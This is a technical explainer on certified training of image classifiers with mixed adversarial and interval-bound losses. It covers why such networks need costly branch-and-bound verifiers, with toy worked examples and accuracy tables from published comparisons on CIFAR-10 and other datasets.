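# Why networks trained with mixed adversarial and bound-based losses need expensive verifiers, and what that does to certified accuracy

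## Certified networks, mixed losses and the proof that comes after training

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If a neural network correctly labels a test image as a frog, and each of those numbers can then move up or down by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the picture looks the same to a person. The network's label may still change, because classifiers that do well on ordinary images often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes. Certifying the network on this image means proving that no allowed change alters the label.

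We cannot get that proof by trying the changes one by one. Even if the values move only in whole steps, the image has up to 5^3072 variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A proof has to cover all of them at once, and the fractional values in between. The values are usually divided by 255, so the largest allowed change, the perturbation radius ε, is 2/255 here. The allowed inputs form a box centred on the original image.

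Certified training methods produce networks on which such proofs succeed for a useful share of images. The most accurate of these networks are trained with losses that combine an adversarial attack with a bound that takes little compute. For many images, only a compute-intensive verifier can then find the proof.

### Margins, attacks and interval bounds

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest one. The margin against a rival class i is a difference of two scores:

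mᵢ(x′) = score of the correct class at x′ − score of class i at x′

With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network is robust on the image if all nine stay positive at every point x′ of the box. Certification therefore requires determining whether the smallest margin anywhere in the box is positive. This problem is NP-hard, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues point out in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), and every known exact method needs exponential time in the worst case.

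Training works on a loss, a number that the optimiser makes small. The usual one, cross-entropy, depends on the margins alone:

loss(x′) = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ(x′)))

The worst-case loss is the largest value of this expression in the box. If it is below ln 2, about 0.69, every margin is positive throughout the box, because a single margin of zero or less would make the loss at least ln 2. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, but computing it exactly is as hard as finding the smallest margin, so every practical method minimises an estimate instead.

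An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box of allowed inputs and shifts every input value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result is outside the box, PGD moves it to the nearest allowed point, then repeats the step. The final point is itself an allowed input, so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss, but it can be far below it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight on which PGD, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no error at a radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search found an allowed change that makes the network classify the image as a two.

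Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an estimate from above. It replaces the value of each neuron by an interval with centre μ and radius r, and carries these intervals through the network layer by layer. At the input, μ is the image and r is ε for every value. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b changes them as follows, where |W| is W with the minus signs of its entries removed:

new μ = Wμ + b  and  new r = |W|r

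A ReLU, the function max(0, x), acts on the two ends of each interval separately:

lower end = max(0, μ − r)  and  upper end = max(0, μ + r)

The new centre is half the sum of the interval's two ends, and the new radius is half their difference. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a toy example, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], the ReLU output in [0, 2] and y in [0, 2], which proves that y is never negative. On a full network, IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. Gowal and colleagues also merge the last linear layer with the subtraction of scores, so that IBP bounds each margin directly. This gives a tighter bound than subtracting separate bounds on the two scores.

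The result is a lower limit lᵢ for each margin. Putting these limits into the cross-entropy yields the bound-based loss that IBP training uses:

IBP loss = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−lᵢ))

The IBP loss is always at least as large as the worst-case loss, and often much larger, because intervals ignore how neurons vary together and so include outputs that no allowed input produces. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-layer example in which the smallest margin in the box is 0.3 but the IBP lower bound is −0.6, so the network is robust there but IBP cannot prove it.

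### What a mixed loss is, and why it is unsound

Gowal and colleagues found that training a network on the IBP bound changes its weights until the intervals become narrow, which makes the bound tight enough to prove many images robust. This adaptation lowers accuracy. In the CTBENCH comparison of Mao and colleagues, a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN-7 classifies 91.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 67.49% after IBP training for a radius of 2/255. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) attributes this drop to over-regularisation, in which the IBP loss systematically underestimates the network's robustness and capacity that could separate the classes is used to narrow the intervals.

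A mixed loss combines the attack's estimate with the one from IBP. The plainest version is MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced:

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss

Setting α = 0 gives pure adversarial training, which uses only the attack loss, and α = 1 gives pure IBP training. On CIFAR-10, the best trade-offs between accuracy and provable robustness came with a bound weight α between 0.001 and 0.01 for a radius of 2/255, and around 0.5 for 8/255.

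SABR (Müller et al.) first runs PGD, then computes the IBP loss over a small box near the point PGD finds instead of over the whole box. The small box has radius λε. To keep it inside the original box, SABR centres it on the point closest to PGD's result that lies within distance (1 − λ)ε of the image. With λ = 0.05 and ε = 2/255, the small box extends only 0.1/255 from its centre in each direction.

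Neither loss is sound, meaning that neither is guaranteed to be at least as large as the worst-case loss. SABR computes its bound over only a small part of the box, and MTL-IBP at small α gives nearly all its weight to the attack loss, which is usually a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose that on some image the attack reaches a loss of 0.3, the worst-case loss is 0.5 and the IBP loss is 8. The mixed loss is then about 0.38 with α = 0.01, which is below the worst-case loss, and about 0.69 with α = 0.05, which is above it. When MTL-IBP is trained for 2/255, the attack searches a larger box than the one the network has to withstand, so the attack loss can also exceed the worst-case loss for 2/255.

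An "unsound" loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but it may still be above it. De Palma and colleagues compared the two on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images, using a long-running verifier's bound in place of the worst-case loss. The networks with the best compromise between standard and certified accuracy had training losses above this reference on average at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Müller and colleagues, and later Mao and colleagues in 2023, argued that a mixed loss works because it tracks the worst-case loss more closely. But the best networks did not have the most accurate losses, which suggests that closeness is not the whole explanation. De Palma and colleagues instead credit expressivity, their term for a loss's ability to move continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss as one parameter changes. The test used only a hundred images from one dataset,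 and it is weaker evidence for expressivity than against the closeness explanation.

An unsound training loss does not weaken a later proof, because the verifier does not use the loss. It computes bounds on the margins from the trained network's fixed weights, the image and the perturbation radius, and it would do the same for a network trained by any other method.

Training with a mixed loss no longer produces a proof of robustness as a by-product. When an image's IBP loss on the finished network is below ln 2, the IBP lower bounds on all the margins are positive, so the loss value itself certifies the image. A low MTL-IBP or SABR loss doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to run a verifier on each image after training.

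These losses were developed over about five years. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues made IBP training work, largely by raising the radius slowly from zero during training, and cut the share of CIFAR-10 images without a certificate at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds then turned out to produce worse networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite the explanation of Jovanović and colleagues that tighter bounds make the objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. In 2022 SABR used an attack to choose which part of the input region to bound. In 2023 Mao and colleagues proposed TAPS, which uses IBP for the early layers and PGD for the rest, and De Palma and colleagues showed that a simple weighted sum was competitive with such methods. The newest methods keep the mixed loss and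 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose outputs or internal features guide the new one.

### Two kinds of verifier and three accuracies

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on each margin and stops. If all the bounds are positive, the image is certified. If any is negative, the result is inconclusive, and running the verifier longer would not help. IBP needs the least computation of the incomplete verifiers. CROWN, which bounds the outputs by linear functions of the input, needs more computation but usually gives tighter bounds.

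Given unlimited time, a complete verifier decides every image by finding either a proof or a counterexample. But every real evaluation sets a time limit for each image, and an image still undecided at the limit counts as not certified. Gowal and colleagues used a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Current complete verifiers use branch and bound, a search that splits an undecided problem into cases and applies an incomplete verifier to each. Müller and colleagues use one such verifier, MN-BaB, and De Palma and colleagues use another, OVAL.

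Three accuracies follow from this, and confusing them is the commonest way to misread a published result:

- Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a stated verifier proves robust within a stated cutoff.
- True robust accuracy is the share on which the network is in fact correct and robust, whether or not anyone has a proof.
- Adversarial accuracy is the share on which a given attack finds no error.

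For the same network, test images and radius, certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy, which is at most adversarial accuracy. None of the three can exceed standard accuracy, the share of unchanged images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy depends only on the network, the images and the radius, but a stronger verifier can raise certified accuracy and a stronger attack can lower adversarial accuracy without any change to the weights.

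The CTBENCH comparison shows how far apart the figures can be. Mao and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 with several methods in one common setup and certified the results with MN-BaB. These are their figures for a radius of 2/255:

| Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (attack loss only) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
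| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |

The table has no column for true robust accuracy because nobody knows it. For the MTL-IBP network it lies between 64.41% and 67.69%, which leaves about 328 images in every 10,000 with neither a successful attack nor a proof. The IBP network leaves about 11 such images, and the PGD network, with a certified accuracy of about 0, leaves roughly 7,240. The estimate of about 0 is based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in 1,000 seconds each. That failure to find a proof is not evidence that the network is fragile. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a similar gap on a larger sample. Its adversarially trained CNN-7 has 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, but a certified accuracy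 of 1.2% on the first 500 test images.

Compared with plain IBP training, the mixed loss improves both standard and certified accuracy at small radii, but mostly standard accuracy at large ones. In the CTBENCH figures, MTL-IBP adds 11.33 percentage points of standard accuracy and 8.42 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, it reaches 54.28% standard accuracy compared with 48.51% for IBP, and 35.41% certified accuracy compared with 35.28%. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the competing methods with the same automated search and likewise found that recent advances were smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii.

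A mixed loss puts less pressure on the network to keep its intervals narrow, so IBP, which takes little compute, can prove less about the trained network. Müller and colleagues trained a series of SABR networks with smaller and smaller boxes and checked each one with verifiers of increasing precision. As the boxes shrank, the share of images that IBP could prove fell quickly, even though all the networks had been trained on IBP bounds. With the complete verifier, the share first rose because the networks were becoming more accurate, and fell only once the boxes were so small that even that verifier began to fail. Neither IBP nor CROWN-style linear bounds could prove the additional certified accuracy. That required branch and bound, for which De Palma's 2026 experiments allow up to 600 seconds per image.

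## Measuring how far cheap bounds fall short

A network with only two inputs and two ReLUs can be robust on a box where neither interval nor linear bounds can prove it. The same bounding errors occur in CNN-7, where they determine how much of the certified accuracy depends on branch and bound.

### A robust input that stays undecided

Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. The network has two hidden neurons and a single margin:

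h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The margin is smallest where h₁ + h₂ is largest. If both neurons are positive, x₂ cancels and the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum is that neuron's value, which is also at most 2. The minimum margin is therefore 0.5, which occurs along the whole edge x₁ = 1, so the input is robust.

IBP starts with the intervals for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both have centre 0 and radius 2, because IBP removes the minus sign from the weight before adding the radii. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 2], and the lower bound on the margin is

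2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5

The margin could be that low only if h₁ and h₂ were both 2 at the same point. But h₁ is 2 only at (1, 1), where h₂ is 0, and h₂ is 2 only at (1, −1), where h₁ is 0. Bounding each neuron with a separate interval loses the fact that both depend on the same inputs.

Linear bounds keep that information. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of the ReLU has a bend at zero. The smallest convex region that contains this graph is a triangle:

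h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z  and  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side of the triangle is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper sides gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

Here x₂ cancels, as it does in the network. Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum is at most 3 and the margin is at least −0.5. This triangle relaxation removes half of the IBP error. The other half comes from the bends. At (1, 1), the second neuron's input and output are both 0, but the triangle allows an output of 1.

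CROWN replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, which can make it looser than the triangle relaxation. In this network, the margin subtracts both neurons, so only the upper sides matter and CROWN also gives −0.5. Both lower bounds are negative, so both fast methods leave the input undecided.

The errors grow with the size of the box. If both inputs range over [−r, r], the true minimum is 2.5 − 2r, the linear bound is 2.5 − 3r and the IBP bound is 2.5 − 4r. IBP can certify the input for r below 0.625 and linear bounds for r below about 0.83, while the network is robust for every r below 1.25. For r between about 0.83 and 1.25, proving robustness requires a stronger method, such as splitting a ReLU at its bend into two linear cases.

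### Why IBP training makes the intervals tight

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure the looseness of intervals by a ratio that they call propagation tightness:

tightness = radius of the smallest interval that contains the true outputs / radius of the IBP interval

A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its intervals are far too wide. In the toy network, the true margin ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, but IBP gives −1.5 to 2.5, so the tightness is 0.5.

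The source of the looseness is easiest to see without ReLUs. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the two radii are

true radius = |W₂W₁|ε  and  IBP radius = |W₂||W₁|ε

The true radius is computed by adding weights before taking absolute values, so weights of opposite sign can cancel. In the toy network, x₂ affects the margin with weight −1 through h₁ and +1 through h₂. These weights sum to 0 in W₂W₁, but their absolute values sum to 2 in |W₂||W₁|.

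For IBP to be exact on every box, all the paths from a given input to a given output must change the output in the same direction. Mao and colleagues show that, if no weight is zero, this means only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d-by-d product matrix can be chosen freely. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100.

A second toy network meets the condition:

margin = 3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

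Raising either input can now only lower the margin. The true minimum is 0.5, at (1, 1), and IBP and the linear bound both give exactly 0.5. IBP training pushes a network towards weights of this kind. With such weights, an input can no longer raise a score through one neuron and lower it through another, which limits the functions the network can represent.

Untrained networks are far from this state because paths with random signs mostly cancel. At initialisation, tightness falls with the square root of a layer's width, to about 0.056 for a linear network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and it falls exponentially with depth. IBP training reverses this because the IBP loss depends on the lower bound of each margin, which is the centre of the interval minus its radius. Weights that cancel each other add little to the output but their full size to the radius, so shrinking them lowers the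 loss while changing the output little. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks, but not for ReLU networks. They show that a small gradient step on the part of the IBP loss that the box adds cannot reduce tightness under certain conditions, one of which is that the IBP radius responds more strongly to changes in the weights than the true radius does.

A mixed loss weakens the pressure to tighten the bounds. Raising every margin bound by 1 lowers the IBP loss by at most 1, and so lowers the MTL-IBP loss by at most α. De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255 for their main CIFAR-10 results. With the smaller value, even a large improvement in the bounds lowers the loss very little compared with a small improvement under attack.

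SABR puts less pressure on a network to keep its intervals narrow because it uses a smaller box. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the interval radius by between 10 and 100. A ReLU layer then reduces the radius, by a larger fraction when the box is small. When the radius is close to zero, neurons with negative inputs output zero and pass on no radius, whereas when it is very large, every neuron passes on about half. Because trained networks have more negative than positive ReLU inputs, the mean radius after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the radius before it. A box with a tenth of the radius therefore comes out of the layer with less than a tenth of the radius, and a network can have a low SABR loss while its intervals over the full box remain wide.

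### Tightness after different kinds of training

Computing a ReLU network's true output interval is intractable, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness for a vanishingly small box around each image, where no ReLU changes state and the network is linear. They checked this approximation against exact values from a mixed-integer solver on a three-layer network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and rose to 2.2% at 0.1.

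Their comparison of training methods on CIFAR-10 uses a four-layer convolutional network, smaller than CNN-7. One of the methods, IBP-R, is mainly adversarial training and uses IBP bounds only as a weak regulariser. Its accuracies come from earlier publications.

| Training method | Tightness at 2/255 | Certified accuracy at 2/255 (%) | Tightness at 8/255 | Certified accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
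| PGD | 0.001 | not reported | 0.007 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

Dividing 1 by the tightness gives the factor by which IBP overestimates the width of the output interval. For the SABR network this factor is about 5.5 at 2/255 and 1.05 at 8/255. For the PGD network at 2/255 it is about 1,000.

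At 2/255, certified accuracy falls as tightness increases. A network therefore does not need high tightness to be certifiable if the verifier is strong enough. At 8/255, the tighter networks do better than IBP-R.

Another experiment used a three-layer CIFAR-10 network trained at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. With IBP training, tightness rose steadily with the radius, up to 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. The pressure towards tight intervals reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and increased it from 0.01 upwards. Of the usual CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 (0.0078) falls between these two values and 8/255 (0.031) is well above them.

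Tightness depends mainly on the size of the box that the training method propagates. Mao and colleagues trained SABR networks with three values of λ, the fraction of the full radius that SABR uses, and varied ε for each. Tightness depended much more on the product λε than on ε itself. In a separate series on CNN-7 at 2/255, they started from plain IBP training (λ = 1) and lowered λ. Tightness dropped sharply, and both standard and certified accuracy improved until tightness fell below 0.5, at λ = 0.4.

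Tightness predicts how badly IBP will do, but it is not enough to predict CROWN's result. It is measured on a vanishingly small box, where no ReLU is unstable, so it includes the error from lost cancellation but not the error from unstable ReLUs, an error that linear bounds such as CROWN also have.

### The verifier gap

Running several verifiers on the same trained network measures the shortfall directly. The verifier gap is the certified accuracy from a complete verifier minus that from a fast one. De Palma and colleagues verified their networks at three levels: IBP alone, the better of the CROWN and IBP bounds, and branch and bound with a cutoff of up to 1,800 seconds per image. The table gives their results for MTL-IBP. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet64 has 1,000, both with images of 64 by 64 pixels. The last column is the gap between branch and bound and the better of the CROWN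 and IBP bounds.

| Dataset and radius | α | IBP (%) | CROWN or IBP (%) | Branch and bound (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 96.67 | 97.17 | 98.38 | 1.21 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.08 | 92.45 | 92.45 | 93.62 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 | 11.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.64 | 34.64 | 35.44 | 0.80 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 23.65 | 26.09 | 2.44 |
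| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 10.87 | 12.13 | 1.26 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certifies none of the 10,000 test images, although the training loss contained an IBP term for every training image. CROWN certifies 5,135 and branch and bound adds 1,189, so almost one in five of the certified images needs branch and bound. The same pattern holds for other forms of the mixed loss. CC-IBP, which mixes the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP, which mixes the logarithms of the two losses, both have 0.00% certified accuracy under IBP. Switching from CROWN to branch and bound raises certified accuracy from 52.37% to 63.78% for CC-IBP and from 47.87% to 61.65% for Exp-IBP.

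The large improvement from IBP to CROWN is consistent with the two kinds of error in the toy network. According to Mao and colleagues, only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii that researchers usually study. With so few unstable neurons, the network is close to linear over the box, so linear bounds recover nearly all the cancellation that intervals lose. They still have the error at the bends, which is small for each neuron but leaves 1,189 provably robust images undecided.

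At 8/255 the gap is only 80 images, and adding CROWN to IBP certifies no additional images. The IBP term has 125 times its weight at 2/255, and its box has four times the radius. If these networks behave like the small one, training at this radius brings tightness close to 1. CROWN has no cancellation to recover when the paths through a network no longer cancel, as in the second toy network, where IBP and the linear bound agree exactly. CROWN can even be looser than IBP. For a ReLU with input between −1 and 2, the lower line h ≥ z allows an output of −1, while the interval's lower end is 0. MNIST shows the same pattern at its larger radius of 0.3.

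A small gap at a large radius is partly the result of tuning. De Palma and colleagues observe that branch and bound is less effective against larger perturbations and that larger α values seem to help there. A developer who picks the α with the best final score will therefore pick a network on which fast bounds alone already provide most of the certified accuracy. The ImageNet64 figure also calls for caution, because verification on that dataset takes so much compute that De Palma and colleagues tried branch and bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05.

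### The same comparison on retrained networks

Kaulen and colleagues retrained CNN-7 with published settings for four methods to check that their software library reproduced earlier results. One of these, CROWN-IBP, is an older method that combines the two kinds of bound in its training loss. They then measured certified accuracy with CROWN and adversarial accuracy with an attack. The last column below gives the difference, which is the share of images with neither a CROWN proof nor a successful attack.

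| Radius | Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | CROWN certified accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Undecided (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.04 | 50.09 | 68.76 | 18.67 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.66 | 46.29 | 64.06 | 17.77 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.35 | 53.21 | 57.50 | 4.29 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.26 | 53.97 | 57.82 | 3.85 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.34 | 32.33 | 38.06 | 5.73 |
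| 8/255 | SABR | 51.67 | 34.47 | 38.77 | 4.30 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.04 | 33.63 | 36.93 | 3.30 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.83 | 33.13 | 35.68 | 2.55 |

At 2/255, the networks trained with the two mixed losses have more than four times as many undecided images as those trained with the two older methods. They have the lowest certified accuracy under CROWN but the highest accuracy under attack. Ranking the four networks by CROWN alone would therefore favor the older methods, whose networks have the lowest standard accuracy and the lowest ceiling on certified accuracy.

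The original comparison lists these figures beside published ones. In the SABR row, the retrained network's 46.29% comes from CROWN, while the 62.84% from the SABR publication comes from a complete verifier. The 16.55-point difference is not evidence that the retraining failed, and it does not isolate the effect of the verifier, because the two figures also belong to different networks. The published CROWN-IBP figures also come from a different architecture and a longer training schedule.

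The MTL-IBP row, however, is a like-for-like comparison. The retrained network's certified accuracy is 50.09% at 2/255, against a published 51.35%, and 32.33% at 8/255, against 34.64%. Kaulen and colleagues call these differences negligible. But the 2.31-point difference at 8/255 is almost three times the verifier gap that De Palma and colleagues measured there, so measuring a verifier gap that small requires running both verifiers on the same weights.

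### Choosing α for the verifier that will follow

Someone training a network has to choose α before the final verification, but the best value depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues describe it as the value that makes the network as verifiable as possible for that verifier while giving up as little standard accuracy as possible. A less precise verifier needs a larger α, because the network's weights have to make up for the looseness of the verifier's bounds.

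The 2/255 MTL-IBP network with α = 0.004 is a good choice for a developer who can run branch and bound, with 80.11% standard accuracy and 63.24% certified accuracy. It is useless on a device that has to issue certificates within milliseconds and can only run IBP, because the device would never issue one. A developer building for that device needs a much larger α and has to accept lower standard accuracy. For a developer who can run CROWN, plain IBP training gives slightly more certified accuracy than MTL-IBP but about 13 points less standard accuracy.

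Even with a complete verifier, α can be too small. De Palma and colleagues compared two CC-IBP networks in a further CIFAR-10 test at 2/255, with a 600-second cutoff. Lowering α from 0.01 to 0.003 raised standard accuracy from 79.95% to 81.93% but reduced certified accuracy from 63.70% to 61.12%. When they varied α over a wide range, adversarial accuracy and the certified accuracy from stronger verifiers sometimes rose and then fell, much as in the SABR series of Müller and colleagues.

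A fast verifier can therefore be a poor guide for choosing between networks that will later go through a slow one. Kaulen and colleagues tested this by ranking their best configurations by certified accuracy, once with fast bounds and once with complete verification. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, the two rankings almost agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over twelve configurations. At 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33 over ten. They had already selected these configurations for good performance under fast bounds, so the range was narrow, and the correlation over all possible settings may well be higher.

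### A test to run before branch and bound

Three quick measurements give a fair idea of how long complete verification will take and how much it can raise certified accuracy: the certified accuracy from IBP, the certified accuracy from the better of CROWN and IBP on each image, and the adversarial accuracy. All three must use the same weights, images and radius.

Call the adversarial accuracy A and the better cheap certified accuracy C, both as fractions. Branch and bound has to work only on the images between them, so

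average time per test image ≤ (A − C) × cutoff

This excludes the time for the attack and the cheap bounds. With a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, the ceiling is about 187 seconds per test image for the retrained MTL-IBP network at 2/255 and about 43 for the IBP network. Actual times are lower because many proofs finish before the cutoff. Kaulen and colleagues measured averages of 47 seconds for their own tuned MTL-IBP networks and 7 seconds for their IBP networks.

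If C is close to A, few images remain undecided, so complete verification will be quick and will barely change the score, regardless of the result from IBP alone. A stronger attack is worth running at this point, since every counterexample it finds removes an image that might otherwise run to the cutoff.

If IBP certifies almost nothing, CROWN certifies a good share and A is well above both, the network was probably trained with a mixed loss with a small α. In this case, branch and bound takes a lot of compute but also raises certified accuracy substantially. De Palma and colleagues gained 11.89 points this way, and the retrained MTL-IBP network suggests that about 18 points could be gained.

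If IBP and CROWN agree but A is several points higher, branch and bound is less likely to certify many more images. At 8/255, the retrained MTL-IBP network has a gap of 5.73 points between A and the accuracy these bounds certify, while branch and bound added only 0.80 points for De Palma and colleagues. These are again two different networks, but the numbers suggest that the verifier spends most of its time at this radius on images it never certifies.

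Verification takes longest when A is high and both fast methods certify almost nothing, which is typical of purely adversarial training. The ceiling on running time is then close to A times the cutoff, and the verifier may reach it because it times out on most images, as with the PGD network in the CTBENCH comparison. It is sensible to try the verifier on a few dozen randomly chosen undecided images before running it on the whole test set.

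## How branch and bound decides one input

Linear bounds prove only that the toy network's margin is at least −0.5, because they cannot match the bends in its two ReLUs. Branch and bound removes the bends one at a time. It splits the box into a part where a neuron's input is negative and a part where it is positive, so the neuron is linear within each part.

### Five cases for two neurons

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the network is

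h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  and  margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

Suppose the verifier splits h₁ first. Where x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, h₁ is inactive and outputs 0, so the margin is 2.5 − h₂. Since h₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5. The margin is therefore positive throughout this part of the box, and the verifier doesn't need to split it further, even though h₂ is still unstable there.

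Where x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, h₁ is active and equals x₁ + x₂. The verifier still has to replace h₂ with the upper side of its triangle, (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

The right-hand side is smallest at (1, 1), where it is −0.5, so the split has not improved the bound in this part of the box. The error at that corner comes entirely from the triangle for h₂.

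The verifier therefore splits h₂ as well, but only within the active part. If h₂ is inactive, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5. If h₂ is active, x₂ cancels and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5. The search tree has five nodes:

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | Lower bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstable | unstable | −0.5 | split h₁ |
| 2 | inactive | unstable | 0.5 | none, proof complete |
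| 3 | active | unstable | −0.5 | split h₂ |
| 4 | active | inactive | 0.5 | none, proof complete |
| 5 | active | active | 0.5 | none, proof complete |

Cases 2, 4 and 5 together cover the whole box, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere and the input is robust.

The same search would fail with interval bounds. In case 5, IBP still gives −1.5, as it did before any split. No unstable neuron remains, so the verifier has nothing left to split and could run forever without a proof. Splitting removes the error at the bends, but interval bounds still don't account for the cancellation of x₂. A complete verifier therefore needs a bounding method that becomes exact once every neuron in a case is either active or inactive.

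### The general procedure

For a single margin, the search runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is positive, the margin is safe and the search ends.
2. Look for a counterexample by running an attack, or by evaluating the network at the input where the lower bound is smallest. If the margin there is zero or negative, the image is not robust and the search ends.
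3. Choose an unstable neuron in the current case.
4. Split the case into one where this neuron is inactive and one where it is active.
5. Bound the margin in each new case. Discard the case if its bound is positive, and otherwise add it to a queue.
6. If the queue is empty, the margin is positive throughout the box. If time has run out, stop without an answer. Otherwise, take a case from the queue and return to step 2.

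The verifier repeats this for every rival class whose margin the initial bounds do not prove positive. The method is complete because a case with no unstable neurons left has an exact bound, and if that bound is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

The second option in step 2 takes only one ordinary pass through the network. In case 1 of the toy example, the linear bound is 0.5 − x₁, which reaches its minimum of −0.5 at x₁ = 1. The network's actual margin there is 0.5, so the true minimum lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the margin is positive, this point is not a counterexample. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, run a full adversarial attack at the start and then use this check during the search.

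An unfinished search still produces a valid bound, because the smallest lower bound among all the cases holds for the whole box (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Fast and Complete*). If the toy search stopped after case 3, that bound would be −0.5, which is correct but does not prove robustness.

A verifier could also split the box along its input values. This works for small networks with few inputs, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one pixel value usually changes the bound very little. Ferrari and colleagues cite earlier work that found splitting ReLUs far more efficient. The verifiers in this section all split neurons when certifying image classifiers.

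### The worst case and the usual case

With k unstable ReLUs, the search may have to fix the state of every one, which gives up to 2^k final cases. The full tree, including intermediate cases, has 2^(k+1) − 1 nodes. For the toy network, the full tree would have seven nodes, but the search needed only five.

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) verified a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 49,402 ReLUs. If 1% of them were unstable on some image, there would be about 2^494 possible final cases. Many of these would contain no input, because the conditions on different neurons contradict each other, but even a tiny share of the rest would be too many to check.

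A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this worst case, because the problem is NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. An efficient algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many that have resisted decades of work. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks and boxes, and it does not predict how long a particular image will take to verify.

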